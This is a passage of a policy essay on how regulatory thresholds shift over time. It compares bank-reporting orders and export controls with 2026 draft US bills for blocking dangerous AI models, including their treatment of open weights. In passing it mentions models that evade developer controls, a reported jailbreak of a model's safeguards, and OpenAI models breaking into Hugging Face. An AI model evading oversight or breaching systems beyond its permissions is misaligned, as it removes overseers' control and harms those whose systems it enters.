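| March 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of California, Texas, Arizona and New Mexico |
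| September 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of Texas and New Mexico |

The second and third orders exempted businesses that an injunction protected, but the government argued that the Ninth Circuit should consider only the first order. FinCEN's announcement of the fourth order, on 2 September, left out California and Arizona, which are both in the Ninth Circuit. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents Novedades and several Texas businesses, welcomed this as progress in *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), but objected that FinCEN was continuing wherever appeal courts had not yet ruled.

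The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, heard the government's appeal in November 2025. One judge called FinCEN's choice of ZIP codes "random", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025). The court had not ruled when FinCEN issued the fourth order, which runs until 1 March 2027.

### The case for the changes

A fixed threshold can become less useful because criminals adapt to it. Anyone who knows that banks report cash transactions above $10,000 can split a larger sum into smaller transactions. If the policy is to detect laundering, officials may need to change the threshold to carry it out. Congress created the targeting power for this reason, so using it to require reports below $10,000 did not break any promise Congress made in 1988.

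Letting inflation erode the general threshold can also be defended. People now make many payments by card that they would once have made in cash, so a $10,000 cash deposit may be more informative than its purchasing power suggests. The low share of reports that police accessed doesn't rule out this defence, because a few reports might be very valuable. In 1994 GAO called the reports extremely useful for detecting and prosecuting money laundering, even though it wanted fewer of them. These points support choosing $10,000 today, but they don't show that the rule still has the reach it had in 1972.

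FinCEN's orders were limited too. They applied to one type of business in particular places, and each had an end date. FinCEN raised the $200 figure to $1,000 after six months. Officials who can lower a threshold also do not always do so. Keely (2026) reported in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* that in November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to sharply lower a separate threshold for keeping information on payments across US borders.

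The order covered only certain ZIP codes, which spared most Americans but also weakened it. FinCEN published the list, so a launderer could drive to a ZIP code that wasn't covered, as the Treasury had warned in 1989. Novedades's customers could do the same, which is partly why the order threatened the business's survival.

The time limit has been weaker than it looks. By March 2027, four successive orders will have covered parts of the Texas border for almost two years. FinCEN has also used the power for a different purpose, to target suspected fraud in child nutrition programmes in Minnesota, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Order on Suspected Minnesota Fraud Takes Effect* (2026). That order, which took effect in February 2026, required banks and money transmitters in two counties to report certain foreign transfers of $3,000 or more. A 180-day limit on emergency restrictions for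 open models would give developers little security if officials could renew the restrictions at their own discretion.

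## Draft federal laws of 2026 on the power to block models

FinCEN stretched a power that Congress had granted decades earlier. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any law on blocking AI models, so it could still decide how tightly to word one. Anthropic had drafted a bill that would let the government stop a dangerous model, but only with a judge's approval. Members of both parties in the House and Senate were working on rival bills.

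### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, after Politico reported on it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The draft is the most direct attempt by a safety advocate to limit what later officials may do.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models. If they found such a risk, they would have 72 hours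 after finishing the assessment to tell the department.

Even if Commerce officials agreed with the evaluators, they would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use.

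Anthropic describes the bill as its June policy framework in legislative form. The framework gave lawmakers several options, and the draft appears to adopt some of the tightest limits on officials. The framework suggested that an agency might seek a ban on new releases if a company had skipped a required test, or if an assessment found a "significant" risk of catastrophe. The draft reportedly requires an imminent risk. The framework also covered automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers, but the draft's reported list does not include it.

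The draft was still private in early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so outsiders could not check which companies it covered. Under the framework, an agency would have reviewed the compute, revenue and spending criteria every year. If the draft also lets the agency change those criteria, officials could cover more developers of open models without changing the figures of $1 billion and 50 people.

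### Stopping open weights before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so an order against an open model has to come before its release. The draft covers releases, and the June framework contains no exemption for open weights. Commerce could therefore presumably ask a judge to stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

The word "imminent" makes it difficult to block a dangerous open model. Officials worried about a closed model can wait until an attack looks likely, because the developer can still switch the model off. Before an open model's release, its developer can argue that no attack is imminent because outsiders don't have the model yet. After the release, the developer can't usefully comply with an order. To stop the model, Commerce would have to persuade the judge that publication itself makes the risk imminent, even if an attack might be months away.

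A judge could reasonably accept that argument for an open model and reject it for an equally capable closed one. Open developers would then face a lower threshold under the same wording, much as Lambert predicted, even though no official had changed anything. The difference would have a real safety reason, but a developer who read only the figures in the law would not expect it.

The warning might also come too late. The evaluators would visit periodically, and the reported terms do not require an assessment before every release, so a company could publish a model's weights between two visits.

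### What later officials could do

If Congress had passed the draft before the November elections, the new Democratic majorities could try to amend it like any other statute. They would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 and 56 seats. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to end debate. The law would therefore be unlikely to change before the next president takes office in January 2029, unless both parties wanted to change it. They might want to after a serious attack, and they could add the change to an annual defence bill, as Congress did with supercomputers in 1997.

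Commerce would have more trouble if it wanted to read "imminent" broadly, because it could only propose its reading to the judge. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of accepting any reasonable interpretation by an agency. This is a much stronger check than developers in the EU have against new Commission guidelines.

The $1 billion threshold may give developers less protection than the word "imminent", because the reported conditions don't include a minimum probability. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion in damage has an expected damage of $200 million, but officials could still say that it poses a risk of more than $1 billion. They could meet the condition by describing a worse catastrophe, without showing that it was likely. Judges would probably hesitate to second-guess them if the evidence were technical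 or classified.

The hardest case is one in which a president uses export law, as the administration did in June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent the licence order to Anthropic, and the draft would require his department to go to court before suspending a model. If a licence requirement counts as a suspension, he would have needed to show a judge an imminent risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, he would probably have failed.

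But the government could answer that it had not suspended anything. Lutnick's letter only required a licence for access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic itself shut the models off for everyone. The draft might have given Anthropic a good case against the order, but whether Anthropic won would have depended on the exact wording of the ban.

Open developers would be more exposed to this argument because posting weights online also makes them available abroad. An export licence requirement could therefore prevent an open release altogether, even while officials insisted that domestic use was unrestricted.

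### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a rival bill whose text is public. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest Llama 3 model, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵, would fall well below this threshold but above the 10²⁵ in Anthropic's framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the Act's threshold at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise it by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but only Congress could lower it.

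The rule on who may change the threshold strongly favors developers of open models, because the Under Secretary can raise the threshold but only Congress can lower it. The supercomputer act, by contrast, makes its threshold easier to lower than to raise. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, the Under Secretary cannot lower the threshold to cover them. And because only Congress could reverse an increase, a cautious official might refuse to raise the threshold even when ordinary models had passed it.

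The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model above the threshold if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would not have to ask a judge first. This is a stronger power than the Secretary would have under Anthropic's draft. It would cover a university or start-up that trained a model this large, because the bill's revenue and spending tests apply only to heavier duties such as audits.

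An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary decision that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing adequate evidence.
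3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order by making a written finding.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding on current facts each time.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, a developer could go to court only to claim that the Act itself is unconstitutional, not to challenge the evidence. After the final order, the developer could sue in the District of Columbia, where a judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The first two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days. AISI found that open models trail closed ones on cyber tests by about the same amount of time.

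If courts decide that weights are speech, the FRONTIER Act could also conflict with the film-censorship rule from *Freedman*, which requires the censor to go to court and prove its case. The act leaves the developer to sue after the restriction has begun, while Anthropic's draft puts the burden of going to court and proving the case on the government.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of serious harm. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm may be far in the future. A Secretary could argue that a model able to help with an attack next year already presents a risk. This reading would make it much easier to stop an open model before its release, and would also let officials restrict many more models.

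### Open models under the FRONTIER Act

Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under the bill, so the Secretary could forbid it. An order could also apply to particular "means or channels of access", so officials could let a company sell access through its own service but bar it from releasing the weights.

Officials might not learn about a release in time to block it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer would have to publish a report on a new frontier model "before or when" deploying it. A company that had only hosted a model would need a new report before it published the weights, but it could publish both on the same day.

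An order issued after release would automatically cover modified copies and new models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and adapted them independently.

The bill's exclusions do little to help open developers. Under one exclusion, a model does not create a catastrophic risk by providing information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, but other foundation models don't count as a source. A company therefore couldn't qualify by showing that an existing open model gives the same answers. It could still argue that the help its model provides is already "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses in its main definition without excluding other models.

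### A ban that depends on the reason given

The FRONTIER Act bans other restrictions more broadly than Anthropic's draft reportedly does. The ban names the president and covers any action with the effect of "suspending, restricting, conditioning, or otherwise limiting" a frontier model, which would clearly include a licence requirement. An official could not rely on another law to restrict a model unless that law expressly mentioned this part of the Act, and a developer could sue to block an order that violated the ban.

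However, the ban applies only if officials act wholly or largely because they see an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter gave no such reason, so Anthropic would have had to prove that it was the real reason. It could have pointed to David Sacks's statement that a jailbreak might help someone make a cyber weapon work. The government could have replied that the ban did not apply because the danger was serious but not catastrophic. An official who feared $500 million in damage would therefore have more freedom to use export law than one who feared $2 billion.

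Officials could also avoid the ban by giving a reason unrelated to safety. In 2026 their main complaints about Chinese open models were alleged copying and unfair trade, and the bill would leave them free to act on those grounds. The bill protects only developers of frontier models, so it would not stop a rule aimed at hospitals or cloud companies that use someone else's model. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would be exempt from emergency orders but would have no protection from other federal powers.

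The bill may also leave states some power to block models. As introduced, it would stop them from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and from requiring an audit or similar approval before release. But it does not clearly cover a state law that simply prohibits dangerous releases, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

Trahan has changed her position on state laws twice. In June she and Obernolte proposed overriding them for three years, in a draft that a safety group criticised as too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their July bill would have overridden state laws with no time limit. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.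 A week later she had not yet published the text of the new bill. Under the outline, federal officials still could not lower the federal threshold, but any state could add stricter rules. An open developer that had relied on the July bill would have lost part of its protection within four months, before Congress had voted.

### The Senate draft and two other House bills

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. According to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also discussing whether to let the Commerce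 Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The bill would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities". Open models would mostly fall outside it while they trailed the leading models, unless officials compared open models only with each other. The White House review framework carries the same risk. The senators had not decided how much power to give the government.

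The bill has been delayed repeatedly. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill the following week, but it was still a draft in mid-October. Thune and Cruz lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

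The House "kill switch" bill would instead require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

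According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and a company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A newly released model has no earnings from the year before, so the bill could not stop its release. Most free open models would never earn that much for their developers. But a company that published a model's weights and sold enough hosted access to qualify could not keep the ability to shut down every copy. Unless the department limited the shutdown duty to the company's own servers, the company would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights.

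Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will be in a better position to try again, because in November House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill appears to set no danger threshold and grant no power to block a model. Supporters of open models may welcome it, but official warnings about Chinese models could later help justify restricting those models.

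| Proposal | Who sets the threshold for blocking | Who may change it | Treatment of open models | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Congress; a judge applies it | Congress; an agency's role in coverage is unclear | No known exemption | Private draft in early November |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress; the Commerce Secretary applies it | The Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold; only Congress can lower it | The Secretary could bar the release of weights but allow hosted access | In House committees; partial revision outlined on 19 November |
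| Senate draft | Undecided | Undecided | No known separate rule | Still a draft in mid-October |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress; Homeland Security orders shutdowns | Congress, as far as is known | Revenue test would exclude most free releases | In a House committee on 26 November |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | No known threshold | Not applicable | Promotes American models and warns about Chinese ones | Advancing in Congress in early September |

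Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain, because a Republican president can veto them. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

### Objections to Anthropic's draft

Critics say Anthropic's draft sets the threshold for government action too high. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* observes that officials could not act on a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies has caused damage on the scale the draft describes.

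Anthropic can reply that the draft's test is the risk of such damage, so officials would not have to wait for the damage to happen. The figures also match those in California's SB 53, which Anthropic did not write. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading AI companies had gone, but he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

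The other main complaint is that a regulated company wrote the rules. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* argues that evaluators would have a conflict of interest if AI companies paid them. The draft forbids tying their pay to the results, but a company might still choose evaluators it expected to be lenient. Anthropic warned about this in its framework and suggested that the government could assign evaluators at random in important cases. It isn't known whether the draft includes this provision.

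Anthropic would also gain directly from a ban on orders like the one it received in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the company called its proposals "sensible" and consistent with the framework. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions even before it received the June order, and legislators from both parties put a similar ban in the FRONTIER Act. Open developers would benefit from these limits too, even if Anthropic wanted them for its own sake.

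The company's position on state laws is harder to defend. In June it wrote that Congress should override them only with a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework. Its draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but the draft appears to leave out some of the framework's toughest measures, such as the power to act on a significant risk that isn't yet imminent.

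A lower threshold would answer the first complaint but let officials block more open models. Congress might still have good reason to choose a lower threshold. If an AI-assisted attack did $900 million in damage, few legislators would want to defend a law that had kept officials from acting on the warning.

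## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Four of the seven cases include limits that later changed. California's law, the EU's AI Act and the 2026 drafts are too new for their limits to have changed, so the table marks them as untested. "Assurance" is a loose word for some of these cases, because often officials published a limit and firms planned around it, but nobody promised that it would stay the same.

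| Case | Who gave the assurance | Who held the power later | What moved the limit | Direction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bills | Senator Wiener and his co-sponsors | The governor and Legislature | Nothing yet, under SB 53 | Untested | 11 months in force |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | The European Commission | Nothing yet | Untested | 16 months since the duties for AI models began |
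| US policy on open weights | Biden's Commerce Department; later President Trump | Trump's administration | A new president; later a reported jailbreak | Looser; then tighter for two closed models, and looser again | Four months; later ten days, then 18 days |
| Supercomputers | Clinton's administration | Congress, Clinton and George W. Bush | Illegal shipments; later faster ordinary computers | Tighter, then looser | Under two years; later increases from 1999 to 2006 |
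| Encryption | Clinton's administration | The same administration | Foreign competition, business demand and perhaps lawsuits | Looser | Two to four years |
| Bank reports | The Treasury, in 1972 and 1989 | Later Treasury officials | Inflation; later a campaign against drug cartels | Tighter, then partly looser | Over 50 years; 36 years for the $200 order |
| Draft laws of 2026 | Anthropic and members of Congress | The next Congress, officials and judges | No law to change yet | Untested | Not applicable |

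### Who moved the limits

In only some of these cases had the people who gave an assurance left office by the time the limit moved, which only partly supports the idea that promises fail mainly because somebody else takes power. The Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's rule, which had exempted open weights. Congress tightened supercomputer rules that Clinton's officials had written. Treasury officials issued the $200 order decades after their predecessors had described a narrower tool.

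A developer can't rely on an assurance just because the person who gave it is still in charge. Clinton's administration loosened its own encryption limits and raised its own supercomputer limit four times. The fastest reversal also came from people still in office. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed new licensing powers, his Commerce Secretary demanded that Anthropic get a licence.

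No advocate outside government gained control of a limit in any of the seven cases, even when advocates had helped sponsor or write the bill, as with SB 1047 and Anthropic's draft.

Presidents and agencies made nearly all the changes. The main exceptions were for supercomputers, where Congress added notices and a waiting period in 1997 and shortened the wait in 2000. But in all four cases where limits moved, a president or an agency already had the power to move them, so the pattern doesn't prove that legislatures keep limits more stable. SB 53 would be a better test because only legislators can change its thresholds, but they haven't yet had to decide whether to.

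### Emergencies, markets and organised users

Some of the deliberate tightening followed alarming events. Congress acted in 1997 after American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Commerce Secretary acted in 2026 after someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Most of the loosening was a response to market changes, as faster chips and foreign competitors gave presidents a reason to relax export controls on computers and encryption.

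However, restrictions often did not tighten after alarming events. Clinton raised the supercomputer limit two months after a House committee reported that China was using such machines for nuclear weapons work. Officials kept the main encryption exceptions after the September 2001 attacks. In 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the White House and six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord on audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move "in the other direction" from the June order on reviewing new models, at a time of rising concern about safety. The bank threshold, by contrast, became stricter for 50 years without any emergency.

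Organised users did well in several cases. Exporters of computers and encryption got much of what they wanted, and the companies that defended open models in July 2026 may have helped stop a measure against Chinese ones. But American banks are well organised too, and the general $10,000 reporting threshold hasn't changed since 1972. One reason may be that exporters could lose sales to foreign rivals, while American banks must all file the same reports and so don't lose customers to each other because of them.

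Wording mattered when somebody could enforce it. A small San Diego shop with no political influence blocked the $200 order in its part of California, and the supercomputer act delayed each of Clinton's increases in the notice level. But companies had no right to enforce the disclaimer in Trump's order. The cases therefore suggest that wording needs a court or a fixed deadline to make it effective, and they don't show that organised users matter more than wording.

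Seven chosen cases can't show how often limits tighten. Limits moved in four of them and later tightened in three, with encryption the exception. Even if those four were a random sample of all regulatory limits, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would be about 19 to 99 per cent. The sample wasn't random, and limits that have gone untouched for decades are easy to overlook because they don't produce the court opinions and audit reports that contested limits do.

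### How one restriction can lead to another

The strongest argument supporters of open models have is that accepting a first restriction makes the next one more likely, and they don't need a rate to make it. In July, Lambert expected a White House order that would probably affect only Chinese models and government use, and he wrote, "This is how the dominoes start to fall." He also urged developers to concede nothing on distillation.

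In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might support makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. This can happen even when there is a sensible distinction between the two decisions, because later voters, legislators and judges may not draw the line in the same place. Safety advocates can therefore distinguish carefully between dangerous and ordinary models and still fail to answer the slippery slope argument.

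A narrow restriction doesn't always lead to a broad one. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no restriction, 40 per cent want a narrow one and 30 per cent want a broad one, and both outer groups prefer the narrow restriction to the opposite extreme. The middle group can pass the narrow restriction with the votes of those who want a broad one, then block the broad one with the votes of those who want none. Volokh describes several ways in which passing the narrow restriction can still lead to the broad one.

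#### Lower costs

One of Volokh's examples is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20 per cent of voters oppose the cameras, 20 per cent want them without face recognition, and 60 per cent want face recognition too. Within each group of supporters, 30 per cent think the cameras cost too much. A proposal needs 55 per cent to pass.

Plain cameras pass with 56 per cent, but cameras with face recognition would have failed at the start with 42 per cent. Once the government has paid for the cameras, their cost is no longer an objection. Face recognition then passes with 60 per cent if adding it costs nothing, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

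A law on dangerous models would fund testers and reporting systems and create legal powers, all of which officials could later apply to weaker models. Something similar happened in two of the older cases. Congress set the threshold for its 1997 supercomputer export notices at 2,000 MTOPS, where exporters already had to keep records. FinCEN could demand reports on transactions above $200 because the reporting system and the power to lower the threshold already existed.

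Stricter rules can also become easier to pass after people evade the first one, since some voters who disliked that rule would still rather enforce it strictly than see others flout it. Volokh calls this an "enforcement need" slope. Money launderers kept their transactions below $10,000, so Congress created the power that FinCEN later stretched. Chip controls followed a similar pattern. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres addressed what Lau and colleagues call a loophole, and members of Congress have since circulated a bill that would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

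This may be the greatest danger for open models, because a national ban on releasing them would be easy to evade. Lambert points out that if China doesn't ban a model too, people who want to misuse it can still get it. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. If China refused, American legislators might try to prevent evasion by restricting downloads, even if Amodei objected. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, warns that earlier proposals in Congress would have criminalised even downloading them.

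#### Changed attitudes

A law can also change what people believe. Voters who don't have time to study a subject may reasonably take a law's existence as evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Volokh expects this to happen more often with complex subjects that seem to call for experts, and AI is such a subject.

None of the seven cases clearly shows this effect. The closest thing is that drafters copy from each other. SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use 10²⁶ operations, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws. But copying a threshold doesn't lower it, and if legislators come to treat 10²⁶ as normal, anyone proposing a lower figure may have to explain why, which would help developers of smaller open models.

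#### Tolerance of small changes

People may let a small change pass because it doesn't seem worth fighting, then do the same with the next one. Volokh adds that reporters are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step than the first.

The slow shrinking of the bank threshold is the closest example, but an imperfect one, because Volokh describes a series of decisions and inflation shrank the threshold without any. The $200 order, by contrast, cut the threshold all at once, and the San Diego shop sued the day after it took effect. Developers of open models may likewise find it easier to organise against one large cut in a compute threshold than against a small one every year.

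A rule can also expand in practice without a change in its wording. Trump's June order made reviews of new models voluntary, but by October Conner was describing the arrangement in Lawfare as a "de facto" licensing system.

#### Shifted political power

A restriction can shrink the group that would have resisted the next one. In another of Volokh's examples, half of voters own guns, and they oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20. The other half support the ban by 75 to 25, so it fails with 47.5 per cent of the vote. If costly training rules gradually reduce gun owners to 40 per cent of voters, the ban passes with 53 per cent, even though opinion within each group has not changed.

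The $200 order might have worked this way if it had lasted. The San Diego shop's owner reported losing customers, and a business that closes can't oppose the next order. Power shifted the other way with supercomputers and encryption, because each relaxation gave more exporters and customers a reason to fight any return to the old limits.

If a law spared most open models, the hospitals, start-ups and cloud companies that use them would still have reason to defend them. But if it stopped the best ones, some of those users would move to closed services and have less reason to do so.

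Volokh thinks it can be rational for voters to oppose even a modest proposal if its backers are known to want more. Some safety advocates did want more in 2023, when they proposed compute thresholds a thousand times lower than SB 1047's. But in Roessler and colleagues' model, the suspicion that backers want more can also defeat a rule that most people would support on its merits.

### What refusing a law would achieve

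Safety advocates can reply that refusing the bargain doesn't bind anyone either. Congress had not passed an AI law by October 2026, as CNA reported, but the Commerce Secretary had still sent his June letter to Anthropic without a judge's approval or a published threshold.

The reply also argues that a legislature with no threshold ready may have to write one in the weeks after an attack, and may ban far more than it would have in calmer times. Volokh accepts the general point that blocking a modest rule can make a harsh one more likely if the public is angry and thinks the government must do something. A commentary in AI Frontiers makes a similar concession from the other side. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, but allows for mandatory outside evaluations before release if necessary, partly because an early warning helps officials avoid "overbroad or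 reactive intervention".

The June letter is good evidence that developers aren't safe without a law. The argument about disasters has less support. No legislature in the seven cases banned far more than it otherwise would have because it had no threshold prepared, and none kept to a prepared threshold after a catastrophe. Encryption stayed free after September 2001, but by then many businesses depended on it. The mild response to the AI incidents of 2026 is also a poor guide, because none of the incidents that the leading companies disclosed was a catastrophe.

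### Revision risk with and without a law

An example with invented numbers can combine the two arguments. Suppose a developer's open model is well below any reasonable danger threshold, and a disaster involving AI happens in 10 per cent of years. Without a law, officials or legislators restrict ordinary open models in 80 per cent of disaster years and 5 per cent of calm ones. The developer's overall risk of restriction is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5 per cent a year.

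Suppose a law with a prepared threshold halves the risk in disaster years, because officials can block the dangerous model and leave the others alone. It also raises the risk in calm years, because it makes further restrictions easier. The table shows the results if this slippage is mild or severe.

| | Risk in a disaster year | Risk in a calm year | Overall risk per year | Chance of five years without a restriction |
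|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 51% |
| Law with mild slippage | 40% | 7% | 10.3% | 58% |
| Law with severe slippage | 40% | 12% | 14.8% | 45% |

The developer in the earlier example needs a 50 per cent chance of lasting five years. It would only just decide to invest without a law, would invest more confidently under a law with mild slippage, and would not invest if the slippage were severe. The law reduces the overall risk as long as the risk in calm years stays below about 9.4 per cent, a little less than double the calm-year risk without the law.

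The result also depends on how common disasters are. The law helps this developer if

d × (points removed in disaster years) > (1 − d) × (points added in calm years),

where d is the chance of a disaster in a given year. With mild slippage, the law removes 40 points and adds 2, so it helps if disasters happen in more than about 5 per cent of years. With severe slippage it adds 7 points, and disasters would have to happen in more than about 15 per cent of years.

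Safety advocates want a law mainly because it might prevent some disasters. If it halved the frequency of disasters to 5 per cent of years, the overall risk of a restriction with severe slippage would fall to 13.4 per cent, which is still higher than without a law. But this comparison counts only the developer's risk of a restriction. It leaves out the people a disaster would harm and the developers above the threshold, whom the law would restrict from the start. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that exemptions based on cost or computing create a "regulatory cliff" for those developers.

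The open-source advocates would be right about ordinary models only if officials could easily extend the law to weaker models. Disasters would also have to be rare, or legislators would have to abandon the prepared threshold after one. If the risk in disaster years stayed at 80 per cent, any slippage would leave this developer worse off unless the law also prevented enough disasters to compensate.

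The safety advocates are right only if disasters are fairly likely without a law, the threshold would survive the political pressure after a disaster, and the law would be difficult to extend. The bank and supercomputer cases give the open-source side some support on the last point, because officials and legislators did build on existing rules. No one yet knows whether an AI threshold would survive a disaster. A threshold would also protect developers much less if officials could bypass it by using another power, as they did with export controls in June.

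## What could make the promise bind

Safety advocates can reduce a developer's risk far more by helping to restrain later officials than by becoming more sincere, as the worked example showed. The table lists seven devices that might restrain those officials, roughly from easiest to hardest for a later government to undo.

| Device | Whom it would bind | How a later government could undo it | What advocates could do |
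|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | The officials who set the threshold | In the United States, the president could probably replace them | Ask Congress for strict voting rules |
| Ordinary statute | Agencies and the president | Pass another statute | Help to write it and lobby for it |
| International agreement | The governments that joined | Withdraw, or claim a security exception | Lobby for it |
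| Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases | AI companies that claim the protection | Repeal the protection | Accept the terms, if they are AI companies |
| Contract with compensation | The government and one developer | Restrict the model and pay | Ask Congress to authorise such contracts |
| Users who depend on open models | Nobody, legally | Accept the political cost | Use open models and help others to |
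| Release of the weights | Everyone, but only for that model | Restrict use, since nobody can recall the copies | Publish a model of their own |

Any device for making the promise bind should make unjustified restrictions harder but still let officials act on strong evidence. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi argues that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what officials decide. He was answering an early objection to the FRONTIER Act, that the regulator could move the thresholds. Under the bill, the regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, but Zvi's argument applies to any law.

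### An independent agency

Monetary policy is the best-known case of using an independent agency to counter time inconsistency. Suppose workers and employers agree on wages while expecting 2 per cent inflation. A government facing an election could let inflation rise to 5 per cent, which would make labour cheaper in real terms and reduce unemployment for a while. But workers who see this coming will ask for an extra 3 per cent, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no fall in unemployment. The usual remedy is to let central bankers set interest rates, give them long terms, and stop politicians from dismissing them over unpopular decisions. Central bankers don't have to win elections, so people have more reason to believe their promise of low inflation.

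An AI board could be independent in the same way. It could lower the threshold when it saw good evidence of danger, without waiting for Congress, and its members would not need to please whoever won the last election. But it would be harder to hold to its task than a central bank, because anyone can check the published inflation rate against a central bank's target, and no comparable figure measures how dangerous a model is.

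In the United States, a Supreme Court decision has made such a board much harder to create. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of any of the three. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to let her return to work. But on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

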